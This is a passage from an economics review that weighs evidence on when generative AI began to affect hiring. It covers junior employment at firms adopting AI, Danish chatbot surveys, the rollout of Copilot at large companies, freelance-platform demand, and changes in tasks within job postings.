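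The 10,433 adopters identified this way make up 3.7% of the firms and 16% of employment. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. Just over half of the adopters are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms.

Hosseini and Lichtinger count workers in the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels as juniors. They first compared all adopters with all other firms, quarter by quarter. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters for years and continued to.

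A firm in trouble might cut staff of every kind, so they also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm. This is a triple difference:

$$(\Delta J_A - \Delta S_A) - (\Delta J_N - \Delta S_N)$$

Here $\Delta J$ and $\Delta S$ are the percentage changes in junior and senior employment, $A$ stands for adopters and $N$ for non-adopters. If junior employment falls by 4% and senior employment grows by 6% at adopters, while junior employment grows by 1% and senior employment by 2% at other firms, the triple difference is (−4 − 6) − (1 − 2) = −9 points. Anything that changes a firm's whole workforce in the same proportion cancels out. When Hosseini and Lichtinger also allowed juniors and seniors in each broad sector to follow their own paths, they again found a fall of about 9% after six quarters.

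Finally, they grouped firms by the quarter in which each one first advertised for an integrator. In the eight quarters before the advert, junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at non-adopters. It began to fall relative to non-adopters about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

The losses were largest in exposed jobs, and exposed tasks also became rarer in adopters' junior adverts. The fall was steepest among graduates of universities of middling prestige and smallest among graduates of the most and least prestigious ones.

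Nearly all of the decline came from hiring. From 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter relative to other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a drop in hiring of about 80%, but they divide by the average for all firms, 5.1 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much bigger and hired about 30 people a quarter on average, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a cut of about 27%.

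The smaller percentage also fits the employment results. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

### Most of the adverts came after the fall began

The comparison by calendar date counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it posted its first integrator advert in 2025. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month advertised for the first time, so only about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so when junior employment began to fall. The number of first-time advertisers peaked at 456 in August 2023 and then stayed around 400 a month until the end of 2024. By mid-2024, when the gap reached 9%, about six in ten adopters had posted their first advert, many only recently.

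The results by adoption date suggest that the gap in mid-2024 should have been much smaller than 9%. If each firm's junior employment falls gradually after its advert and is 8% lower after eight quarters, the average fall across all 10,433 firms in mid-2024 would be only 1% to 2%. In that case, most of the gap must have come from something other than the effect that follows an advert.

Some firms may have used AI long before they posted an advert, so the advert is an imprecise date for adoption. Firms may also have cut hiring because they expected to use AI later, or something else may have hit this type of firm in 2023. In all of these cases, junior employment at firms that advertised late should have fallen before the advert. For a firm that first advertised in late 2024, the preceding eight quarters are the period in which the calendar comparison shows the fall. But the results by adoption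 date show no decline before the advert.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. The figure of 8% after eight quarters is also less representative than it looks. Because the data end in March 2025, it can only come from firms that had advertised for integrators by early 2023, probably about a tenth of the adopters or fewer. About half of those firms were already advertising before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

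Across all the firms in the study's sample, junior employment stopped growing in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. The study is therefore better evidence about which firms lost junior workers than about when adoption caused the loss.

### Firms choose whether to adopt

Whatever leads a firm to advertise for AI staff may also change the rest of its hiring. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 could freeze junior hiring in 2023 and start an AI project to reassure investors. The freeze would look like an effect of the project even if the earlier overhiring caused it.

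The sector controls help only partly, because the sectors are broad. The information sector, for example, includes newspapers and broadcasters as well as software companies. If software companies were more likely to adopt AI and also more likely to shrink for other reasons, the estimated effect of adoption would include their slump.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether adopters were more sensitive to interest rates. Between 2015 and 2021, junior employment at adopters reacted no more to surprise changes in monetary policy than at other firms. This is useful evidence, but interest rates rose much less in those years than in 2022 and 2023.

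Some of their other results look like the end of a boom. Between early 2018 and late 2022, junior employment in exposed jobs, relative to less exposed jobs, grew about 14 log points more at adopters than at other firms. Half of that relative gain had disappeared by early 2025.

Senior employment may show something similar. It grew by about 10% relative to non-adopters in the eight quarters before a firm's first integrator advert, but hardly grew in the eight quarters after. Hosseini and Lichtinger take the lack of a fall as a sign that adoption didn't affect seniors. But measured against its earlier growth, senior employment slowed by about as much as junior employment fell. Firms may have tended to advertise for AI staff just as a period of rapid growth was ending.

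There is also a problem that makes the estimate too small. Many of the supposed non-adopters have employees who use chatbots without any integrator on the staff. If a share $s$ of the comparison firms respond to AI in the same way as adopters, the comparison captures only

$$\text{measured effect} = (1 - s) \times \text{true effect}$$

With $s$ at 40%, a measured fall of 9% would mean a true fall of 15%.

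To check for adopters they had missed, Hosseini and Lichtinger also counted every firm where at least one employee's LinkedIn profile described integrator work. This almost quadrupled the number of adopters, to 38,441, but the estimate stayed at about 9%. The check finds firms that gave this work to existing staff, but not firms where people just use ChatGPT to write emails.

### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

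For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The late 2024 survey received answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked these answers to government records of everyone's monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. The records also cover colleagues who didn't answer and people who had left.

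Chatbot users earn more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encourages chatbots and 4% if it doesn't. The records show that they already earned more before November 2022. Since then, their earnings and hours have changed no more than those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same holds for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. In the survey, 97.7% of users also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

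After ChatGPT's launch, users changed occupation more often than non-users, and those who switched tended to move into better-paid work. Too few switched to affect average pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared the 43% of workplaces that explicitly encourage chatbots with the others. Total hours, the rates at which jobs appeared and disappeared, and the share of staff early in their careers changed in the same way in both groups. The early-career share is about 8%, and the estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point.

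Early-career employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, by about 0.6 points of total employment in those occupations between October 2022 and December 2024. If every encouraging workplace had lost as many young workers as the estimates allow, they would account for

$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ points}$$

or less than a quarter of the decline. Differences between firms in their encouragement of chatbots therefore can't explain most of it.

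This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the method measures only differences between workplaces. If every firm hired fewer beginners because its managers had read about ChatGPT, hiring would have fallen together at workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that didn't, and the comparison would show no effect. Economists call this problem the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers from adopters to other firms must be small, but they accept that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI could have contributed to the overall decline.

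### Why the two results differ

Differences between Denmark and the United States probably don't explain much. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, hiring and firing are about equally easy in both countries, and Danes have taken up chatbots at a similar rate to Americans. The Danish data also end only three months before the American data.

The choice of outcome matters more, because earnings and hours describe people who have jobs and so can't show whether a firm left a junior post empty. The Danish figures for early-career workers are the fairer comparison. If workplaces that encouraged AI use had lost 9% of their young workers, as American adopters did with their juniors, those workers' 8% share of staff would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest change the estimates allow.

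Different definitions of adoption best explain the remaining difference. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of data on firms' use of AI, Babina (2026) argues that different measures capture different things and can therefore lead to different conclusions. Here one measure counts the 3.7% of firms that advertised for someone to build AI systems, and the other counts the 43% of workplaces where the employer favors the use of chatbots.

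Suppose Danish firms that build AI into their work employ 16% of workers, as in the United States, and that all of them encourage chatbots. If they cut young staff by 9% and other firms changed nothing, the average fall at encouraging workplaces would be

$$9\% \times \frac{16}{43} \approx 3.3\%$$

or 0.27 points of the 8% share. That is within the Danish limit, so both results could be right if only firms that rebuild their work around AI hire fewer beginners.

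Many workers in the Danish comparison group also use chatbots. Where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41% of workers had used one at work, compared with 76% where employers offered encouragement alone. If the effect on hiring were proportional to the share of staff who use chatbots, comparing these workplaces would capture less than half of the effect.

A limit of 2% is also less strict than it sounds. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that American workers report saving only 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours with generative AI. If firms had cut staff by the full amount, employment would have fallen by about 2%. Meng and Chen re-estimated two American comparisons that had found no clear effect on employment and concluded that neither can rule out a fall of that size. The Danish results are more informative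 because, by Meng and Chen's calculation, they rule out job losses greater than about a third of the time saved, though this calculation relies on several strong assumptions.

Studies of job adverts disagree in a similar way. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that adopters' total postings fell relative to other firms' from early 2023, which they take as a sign of weaker demand for workers. But the San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* finds no reduction in postings at firms or in industries that use more AI. The bank's economists point out that their totals could hide cuts in some occupations if firms advertised more jobs in others.

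### When a contract review decides the date

The ideal experiment would give AI to some firms at random. Large companies' purchasing routines come close. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub, the platform that sells the coding assistant Copilot. These firms employ 38% of American programmers. (Dillon works for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub.)

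In companies like these, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff have to approve new software before a programmer can install it, and getting them together takes effort. They already meet for the regular review of the firm's GitHub contract, so that is the easiest time to add Copilot. The companies had fixed these review dates before the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. Firms with a review in early 2023 therefore had an earlier chance to buy it than firms with a review a year later, but were not obviously different in other ways.

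Raymond and Dillon compared firms after their review with firms still waiting for theirs. One year after the review:

- reviewed firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot
- they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month
- separations and the total number of technical staff had not changed.

The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed firms, most of which did not adopt because of the review. To find the effect on those that did, economists divide the difference in hiring by the difference in adoption:

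$$\text{effect of adopting} = \frac{\text{difference in hiring}}{\text{difference in adoption}}$$

Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot would cut quarterly hiring of technical workers by 29%, from about 55 to about 39 at the average firm. Dividing 7.6% by 0.20 gives a larger cut of 38%. Both figures assume that the review affects hiring only through Copilot.

Two checks support the result. Reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot existed, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards. A general budget squeeze at review time would probably have affected hiring in both cases.

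Almost all of the decline in hiring was among beginners in jobs that consist mostly of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers, and of systems and infrastructure engineers, didn't change. Firms became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people with about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before.

For this group of firms and workers, hiring fell within a year after adoption. The average firm has 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2% of its staff. A study of total headcount could therefore easily find no effect in the first year or two, even if a firm had halved its hiring of junior programmers.

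The same data also show that much of the slump had other causes. At firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that contractions affecting whole occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. They also confirm that adopters had been hiring more people than non-adopters before Copilot's launch.

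Their estimate applies to firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, and these firms may respond differently from those that eagerly bought it at once. It covers one tool and one kind of work, and nobody has found a similar experiment for receptionists or claims clerks. It also leaves out any anticipation that all firms shared. If firms still waiting for their review had already slowed junior hiring because they planned to buy Copilot, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

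### Hiring less because AI is coming

Hosseini and Lichtinger find it surprising that junior employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and give a simple model of why a firm might do this.

In the model, a firm chooses how many people to employ now and how many next period. Hiring someone costs $h$ on top of the wage $w$, and laying someone off costs $\phi$. If the firm expects to keep everyone, a new worker costs $w + h$ today. If it expects AI to make some workers unnecessary, so that it will have to lay people off, each extra hire also brings a future layoff closer:

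$$\text{cost of a hire today} = w + h + \beta\phi$$

Here $\beta$, a number slightly below 1, converts a future cost into today's money. Because each worker costs more, the firm employs fewer people now, even though AI hasn't yet changed what they do. How many fewer depends on how quickly the value of extra workers declines. In a common version of the model, employment is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{w + h + \beta\phi}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

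where a higher $\alpha$ means that the value of extra workers declines more slowly. With the invented values $w$ = $60,000, $h$ = $5,000, $\phi$ = $6,000, $\beta$ = 0.95 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the expected layoff raises the cost of a worker from $65,000 to $70,700, and the firm employs about 15% fewer people.

The logic is sound, but the model fits junior jobs poorly because it leaves out quits, and young workers leave often. At the average adopter, about 12 juniors left each quarter, which is more than 20% of the junior workforce in a year. A firm that needed a fifth fewer juniors next year could just not replace those who left, so it would have little reason to stop hiring now to avoid layoffs later.

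Training gives firms a better reason to cut junior hiring before AI replaces anyone, and this reason doesn't depend on layoffs being expensive. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a beginner is valuable to a firm mainly because they will become experienced. The hire may no longer be worth making if managers think AI will soon do much of what experienced staff do, or that beginners will learn less because AI does their practice work.

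The evidence that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI is weak. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that mentions of "AI" in companies' earnings calls, where executives talk to investors, began to rise in the last quarter of 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Managers were clearly thinking about AI within months of ChatGPT's release. But executives talk about whatever investors ask about, and companies that sell AI products mention it too. If mentions do track expectations, anticipation began in late 2022 at the earliest, so it can't explain why postings for exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022.

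Hosseini and Lichtinger also give eight examples of companies that made announcements about AI in early 2023. Only IBM's clearly fits the model. In May 2023 its chief executive said the company expected to pause hiring for about 7,800 jobs that AI could replace in the coming years. Dropbox, Meta and the news site CNET announced layoffs, whereas firms in the model avoid that costly step by hiring less. The other four companies announced new products, such as an assistant for Morgan Stanley's financial advisers and a system that takes drive-through orders at Wendy's.

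Surveys of intentions also overstate what firms go on to do. In an April 2024 survey that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, 78% of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. Layoffs on that scale did not follow, and separations of young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen since 2022.

Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that gives better evidence on whether expectations change hiring. Employers in the experiment came to expect more automation but did not plan to hire fewer people as a result. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs that complement AI and more spending on training.

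This result counts against anticipation as a major cause, because it isolates the link from beliefs to hiring that the theory depends on. It isn't conclusive, though, because a short piece of information in a survey is a much weaker prompt than months of news about ChatGPT and pressure from a board, and managers might change their plans only once competitors do. The experiment also measured plans rather than actual hiring.

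The trend in junior employment before the integrator adverts is a second piece of evidence against anticipation. Firms that advertised in 2024 had presumably been thinking about AI during 2023, but their junior employment did not decline before the advert. Hosseini and Lichtinger use this flat period to argue that no other shock was at work. It also counts against their own suggestion that firms cut hiring well before they adopted AI.

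If firms held back on hiring because they overestimated what AI would soon do, hiring should later recover. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention this possibility. But more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, the gap for young workers in exposed jobs was still widening in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll records. That suggests either that the early expectations were right or that something else was holding hiring down.

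### Cuts that firms blame on AI

Announcements like IBM's are also weak evidence because a company may blame AI for cuts it made for other reasons, which critics call "AI washing". According to Frank and colleagues, the real reasons are usually cost-cutting, over-hiring during the pandemic or poor performance.

Executives have an obvious motive to attribute job cuts to AI rather than to overhiring in 2021. Overhiring is a mistake, while using AI to do more with fewer people sounds like good management, and investors may reward it. Meta's announcement in March 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. The company cut 10,000 jobs and closed 5,000 open posts a few weeks after setting up a team to speed up its work on generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger count this as an adjustment to AI, but the Reuters report they cite calls it an "efficiency push".

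Outsiders can rarely prove that a particular company is AI washing, because a firm can have over-hired and also believe that AI will let it manage with fewer people. Frank and colleagues support the charge with press articles and studies that find little effect of AI on wages or hours. This evidence shows that AI washing is plausible, but not how common it is.

The contrast between what executives say in public and in private is more telling. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, where executives had no investors to impress, 89% of those in America said that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. Either the companies in the headlines are unusual, or public statements overstate AI's role. Firms might also keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting staff and politicians, but they would have less reason to do so in a confidential survey.

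When firms falsely blame AI for job cuts, the news can show a turning point that didn't happen in the labour market. Announcements that blame AI could only become common once the public had heard of ChatGPT, so they would cluster after November 2022 whatever was causing the cuts. Counting them would therefore show when AI became a convenient explanation, which may not be when it began to affect hiring. Raymond and Dillon's estimate of Copilot's effect on junior programmers avoids this problem because it uses purchase records and job starts rather than stated reasons.

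## What do online freelance markets show about timing?

The large companies in Raymond and Dillon's study had to complete a contract review before their programmers could use Copilot. A small business that buys blog posts on Upwork or Fiverr, websites where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs, needs no such approval. Its owner could try ChatGPT the week it came out and use it instead of posting the next job. If generative AI can replace paid work, the effect should appear on these platforms first, and soon after a tool's release.

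Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for freelance writing jobs had fallen by a fifth to a third relative to work less exposed to AI. Posts for design jobs seem to have started falling a few months earlier, after the first popular image generators came out, though the evidence for this is weaker.

### Why freelance work reacts first

Cutting back on freelancers costs a client almost nothing. *AI's first substitution*, by Ara Kharazian of Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, notes that clients pay no severance and can let contracts lapse. Freelance work also comes in separate tasks, such as a logo or a bug fix, that require little knowledge of the client's business. An employee's job combines many tasks, including meetings and dealing with clients, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, so a tool that does one of them well rarely replaces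 the person.

The slow pace at which headcounts change also hardly matters in freelance markets. On the platform that Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, clients expected about half of all jobs to take three weeks or less, so a change in their decisions shows up almost at once. Clients also have little reason to stop buying blog posts today because a tool might write them next year.

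A release date is therefore a better treatment date here than in ordinary employment, though ChatGPT's launch still coincides with rising interest rates.

### Writers after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who write, edit or proofread with people in less exposed occupations. Jobs and earnings in the two groups followed parallel trends until ChatGPT came out. After that, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others, and the gap widened over the remaining five months of data.

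The 2% figure is probably much too low. Most freelancers get no new job in a given month, so Hui and colleagues couldn't take logarithms of the number of jobs. They used a similar function that accepts zeros, but for counts as small as these its changes don't translate into percentages. Their other estimates give a better idea of the size. The share of writers who got any new job in a month fell by about 10%, and those who did get work took on 4.7% fewer jobs:

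$$0.90 \times 0.953 \approx 0.86$$

That is a fall of about 14%. The true fall may be larger, because the team collected profiles only in April 2023 and so missed anyone who had already closed their account.

Job posts measure clients' demand more directly. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.39 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large unnamed platform. They grouped posts by the skills that clients asked for, and compared writing, software and engineering jobs with data entry, video and audio jobs. In the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the first group fell by 21% relative to the second. The relative fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. Other estimation methods gave overall falls of 16% to 21%, and there was no significant effect in tests with false launch dates.

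The comparison group isn't ideal, because chatbots can also help with data entry. If chatbots reduced demand for that work too, the true fall was larger. Demirci and colleagues also left out some types of work, such as social media marketing, because demand for them hadn't moved in parallel with the comparison group before the launch, though they report that this choice made little difference.

Before November 2022, posts for the exposed jobs kept pace with the others, even after ordinary job postings for software developers began to drop in spring 2022.

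Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found a similar decline in data on 1.6 million jobs. Relative to other work, posts for exposed work fell by about 20% and the total value of completed contracts fell by about 27% (converted from log estimates). This may not independently confirm the finding of Demirci and colleagues, because the two teams count nearly the same number of skill tags (2,719 and 2,712) and so may have studied the same platform.

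Freelancers' bids fell by only about 15%, so more people competed for each remaining job. Some of them had moved into programming, which ChatGPT made easier to enter, even though demand for programming was also falling. Because freelancers' earnings reflect this extra competition as well as the drop in demand, they are a less direct guide to timing than job posts.

The evidence is less consistent for programming than for writing. Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in programming posts, while Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change on average in the mostly technical work where they expected AI to help experts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more after the launch, while translators completed fewer and earned less.

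### Image generators as a second date

If something other than AI, such as high interest rates, had cut demand for freelance office work in 2022, demand for writing and design would probably have fallen together. If AI tools were responsible, demand for design should have fallen after the image generators arrived in mid-2022, and demand for writing only after ChatGPT's release.

In Demirci and colleagues' data, job posts declined in the order we would expect if AI were the cause. They date the image tools (DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) from 20 July 2022, when the first opened to the public. Over the following year, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to data entry, video and audio work. This relative fall was already about 13% in the months before ChatGPT's launch, when posts for writing and coding had not yet fallen behind.

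Hui and colleagues ran the same check on Upwork and found almost identical effects for designers and writers, with designers' monthly jobs down 2.1% and earnings down 5.2%. They measured the change for designers from April 2022, when OpenAI first released DALL-E 2. Their data start in January, so there are only a few earlier months in which to check whether designers had been keeping pace with others. The Federal Reserve had also just begun raising interest rates, so this version of the check does little to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates.

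Other results weaken the design evidence further. With one of their four methods, Demirci and colleagues found a fall of only about 6% before ChatGPT, which was not statistically significant, and no fall in 3D modelling. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), Liu and colleagues found no drop in image work and suggested that the tools were still too narrow. Teutloff and colleagues put graphic design in their unaffected group, where posts grew after ChatGPT's launch.

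The two dates therefore give some support to AI as the cause, mainly because writing fell when it should have and not before.

### Which freelance work grew

Teutloff and colleagues sorted more than 3 million posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 types of work. They called a type substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert, and complementary if it still required an expert but the expert could do it at least twice as fast with the model.

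Posts for substitutable work fell by 25% relative to unaffected work. In absolute terms they fell by 7%, so most of the gap came from growth in unaffected work. Growth elsewhere also accounts for part of the gap in the American payroll data. Demand fell by 59% for writing "About Us" pages and by 23% for translation between Western European languages. Demand for machine-learning work rose by 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

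The decline in writing posts that began with ChatGPT continued after 2023, according to newer data. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Over the next year, content writing's share of posts dropped from about 1.8% to 1.3%.

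Chin and colleagues also compared 63 types of work. In 43 of them, the change in demand was consistent with simple substitution. Types of work that people use ChatGPT for heavily lost share on Upwork, and types they use it for less gained share. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace.

Posts that ask for AI skills or tools offer fixed budgets about 52% larger than other posts of the same type in the same month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers work about 41% more hours on these contracts. Clients seem to be buying bigger projects rather than paying more for each hour.

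### Following the money

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's records of what its business customers spend. Unlike job posts, these records can show whether the clients who stopped hiring freelancers were the ones who started paying for AI. He followed firms that had bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022 and tracked their payments to seven platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

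The platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI providers' share rose from nothing to 2.85%. To connect the two, Stevens compared the firms that had relied most on freelancers before ChatGPT with those that had relied on them least. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the platforms' share of their spending by about 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised the AI providers' share by 0.8 points more. His substitution estimate is the ratio of these changes:

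$$\frac{\text{extra rise in AI share}}{\text{extra fall in freelance share}}$$

Stevens estimates that firms spent about $0.03 more on AI for each $1 less they spent on freelancers. The rounded changes imply about $0.05 (0.8/15), and the 20- to 25-fold saving he reports implies $0.04 to $0.05. For firms that had relied somewhat less on freelancers, the estimate is $0.30, which is statistically significant only in the last quarter. He thinks the true figure lies between $0.03 and $0.30.

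The ratio is not the price of having AI do a freelancer's work, because a firm that finishes its new website, spends $1,000 less on freelancers and buys a $30 chatbot subscription would fit the estimate even if the chatbot replaced nobody. Stevens also ranked firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, so some of the heaviest users were probably in an unusually large project and would have cut back anyway. He acknowledges that the heaviest users had spent significantly more in late 2021, which suggests that their spending was already falling.

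It is also hard to tell from the records when substitution began. Stevens dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022, a month too early, and total spending on the platforms did not begin to fall steadily until around the third quarter of 2024.

Moretti (2026), in *What the jobs report won't show*, reports an update in which 58.5% of the firms that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped by the first quarter of 2026, eight percentage points more than in the second quarter of 2025. About 5.7% of the remaining firms stopped in an average quarter both before and after mid-2025, so firms did not leave faster, although Moretti calls the change an acceleration. Some would have stopped without AI, and the figures leave out firms that began using freelancers after 2022.

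Stevens says his results don't show what happened to total employment. Firms may have hired engineers to run their AI systems, or given the work to their own staff, and Ramp's data on AI providers and freelance platforms wouldn't capture either change. The ratio also shouldn't be applied more widely. Across all the firms, the AI providers' share of spending rose by about 5.5 times as much as the freelance platforms' share fell, so most AI spending must have gone on something other than replacing freelancers.

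### From freelancers to employees

Employees don't necessarily lose work when freelancers do. If a marketing assistant now writes the company blog with ChatGPT, the freelancer who used to write it loses a client, and the assistant's job may become more secure. Teutloff and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why clients sought fewer novices for complementary work.

Their results by job length are the closest these studies come to evidence on ordinary employment. The table shows how posts for substitutable work changed after ChatGPT's launch, relative to posts for unaffected work.

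| Expected length of the job | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% (not significant) |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% (not significant) |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% (not significant) |

The estimates shrink steadily as jobs get longer, though those for longer jobs are imprecise. The prompt fall in freelance writing shows that employers could have handed some tasks to a chatbot by early 2023. It doesn't imply that they cut staff then, because a permanent job is a much longer commitment than any of these freelance jobs.

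The pattern by experience also differs from the one in payrolls, where the losses fell mainly on the youngest employees. In substitutable freelance work, posts for experienced freelancers fell by about 26% and posts for novices by about 17%, and Hui and colleagues found that a strong record didn't protect freelancers either. Novices did worse only in complementary work, which includes much of the programming. Posts for novices in that category fell by about 15%, while posts for experienced freelancers hardly changed. That is closer to what Raymond and Dillon found for junior programmers at large companies.

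Freelance markets are most useful for ruling out early dates for AI's effect on hiring. GPT-3 had been available to some developers since 2020, but demand for freelance writing kept pace with demand for other freelance work until ChatGPT came out. If language models weren't replacing writers whom clients could drop within a week, they are unlikely to have been replacing accountants or receptionists in spring 2022, when postings for jobs exposed to AI peaked. Employers may still have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but freelance data can't test this because clients who buy one article at a time have little reason to plan ahead.

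## When did the tasks within jobs and the mix of occupations begin to change?

A client who no longer needs a freelance translator stops posting jobs. An employer with a translator on staff can instead let a chatbot write first drafts and have the translator check them, look after clients or take on more work. The translator's job has changed, but payrolls, unemployment claims and vacancy counts stay the same.

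The evidence gives only rough dates for these changes. By the second half of 2023, some American firms were using AI for tasks that workers had done, and American job postings seem to have shifted away from tasks exposed to AI around then. By late 2024, between 8% and 17% of Danish chatbot users had new tasks because of the tools. The mix of occupations among American workers shows no change in trend at ChatGPT's launch.

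### Why job content needs its own evidence

Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model of a firm's tasks to explain how AI changes its need for junior staff. In simplified form,

$$\Delta L_J = -\,\text{displacement} + \text{productivity} + \text{reallocation}$$

Displacement is the hours juniors used to spend on tasks that AI now does alone. Productivity is the change in the hours they need for the tasks they keep, and reallocation is the hours they now spend on tasks that senior colleagues used to do.

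Suppose a team's juniors work 1,000 hours a month. AI takes over 200 hours of routine letters and cuts the time they need for the other 800 hours of work to 700 hours. If they then take on 300 hours of work from their seniors, the firm needs as many juniors as before, although 30% of what they do is new. If they take on no new work, the firm needs 30% fewer juniors.

The tasks within a job could change before hiring does, because an employer can reassign tasks quickly. They could also change afterwards, when a firm that has stopped hiring divides the work of people who leave among the remaining staff. Knowing when one changed is therefore little help in dating the other.

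Standard sources can't show when the tasks within jobs began to change. The O\*NET database, on which most exposure scores rest, updates its task descriptions for each occupation about every five years. Bick, Blandin and colleagues, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, began asking workers about AI use in each of their occupation's ten most important tasks only in August 2025.

### Exposed tasks in job postings

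Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement in 355,013 postings by 1,000 firms, which they matched to O\*NET's task descriptions in two steps:

1. A program compared the words in each posting with every task description and kept the 50 most similar tasks. It gave extra weight to the part of the posting that lists duties.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the posting and the 50 candidates and picked the tasks that the job required. The median posting ended up with eight.

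They then calculated how often each task appeared in a firm's postings for a given occupation and level of seniority, before and after the end of 2022. If $s_0$ is the earlier share of postings and $s_1$ the later one, the growth rate is

$$g = 100 \times \frac{2\,(s_1 - s_0)}{s_1 + s_0}$$

This formula also works for tasks that appear in only one of the two periods. A task that drops from 20% of postings to 17% has a growth rate of −16.

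Exposed tasks became rarer in junior postings at firms that advertised for people to build AI into their work, compared with other firms. Each standard deviation of exposure lowered a task's growth rate by about 4 points. The most exposed tasks are about four standard deviations above the least exposed, so their growth rates differ by about 16 points. Senior postings showed no such fall. The junior result also holds within the same firm and occupation, so it doesn't come from adopters advertising for different occupations.

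The result is statistically fragile. The junior estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the difference between juniors and seniors has a p-value of 0.049 in one version and 0.072 in a stricter one.

The matching could also go wrong if an employer describes a duty in unusual words, because the right task may not be among the 50 candidates. GPT-4o-mini has to choose from that list, so it can't invent a task, but it can choose the wrong one. It rated 98.5% of its own choices as explicitly described or strongly implied in the posting, but human readers might disagree.

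Random mistakes would only blur the estimate. To produce a false result, the mistakes would have to change after 2022, mostly in adopters' junior postings. Employers who draft postings with ChatGPT could cause something like this. Wiles and Horton found that such postings are more generic, and adopters probably started drafting this way sooner than other firms. But they would presumably use ChatGPT for senior postings too.

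The analysis compares one period before ChatGPT, from the third quarter of 2021 to the end of 2022, with one period after it, from the start of 2023 to April 2025. Exposed tasks could have begun to disappear at any point in the later period, or could already have been disappearing in 2022, so the "after 2022" timing is an assumption of the test.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether tasks that used to appear mainly in senior postings had moved into junior ones, and found no sign of it. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a shift as large as the fall in exposed tasks, so this is weak evidence that juniors aren't taking on more advanced work. Because O\*NET's task list is fixed, the method also can't detect new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's output.

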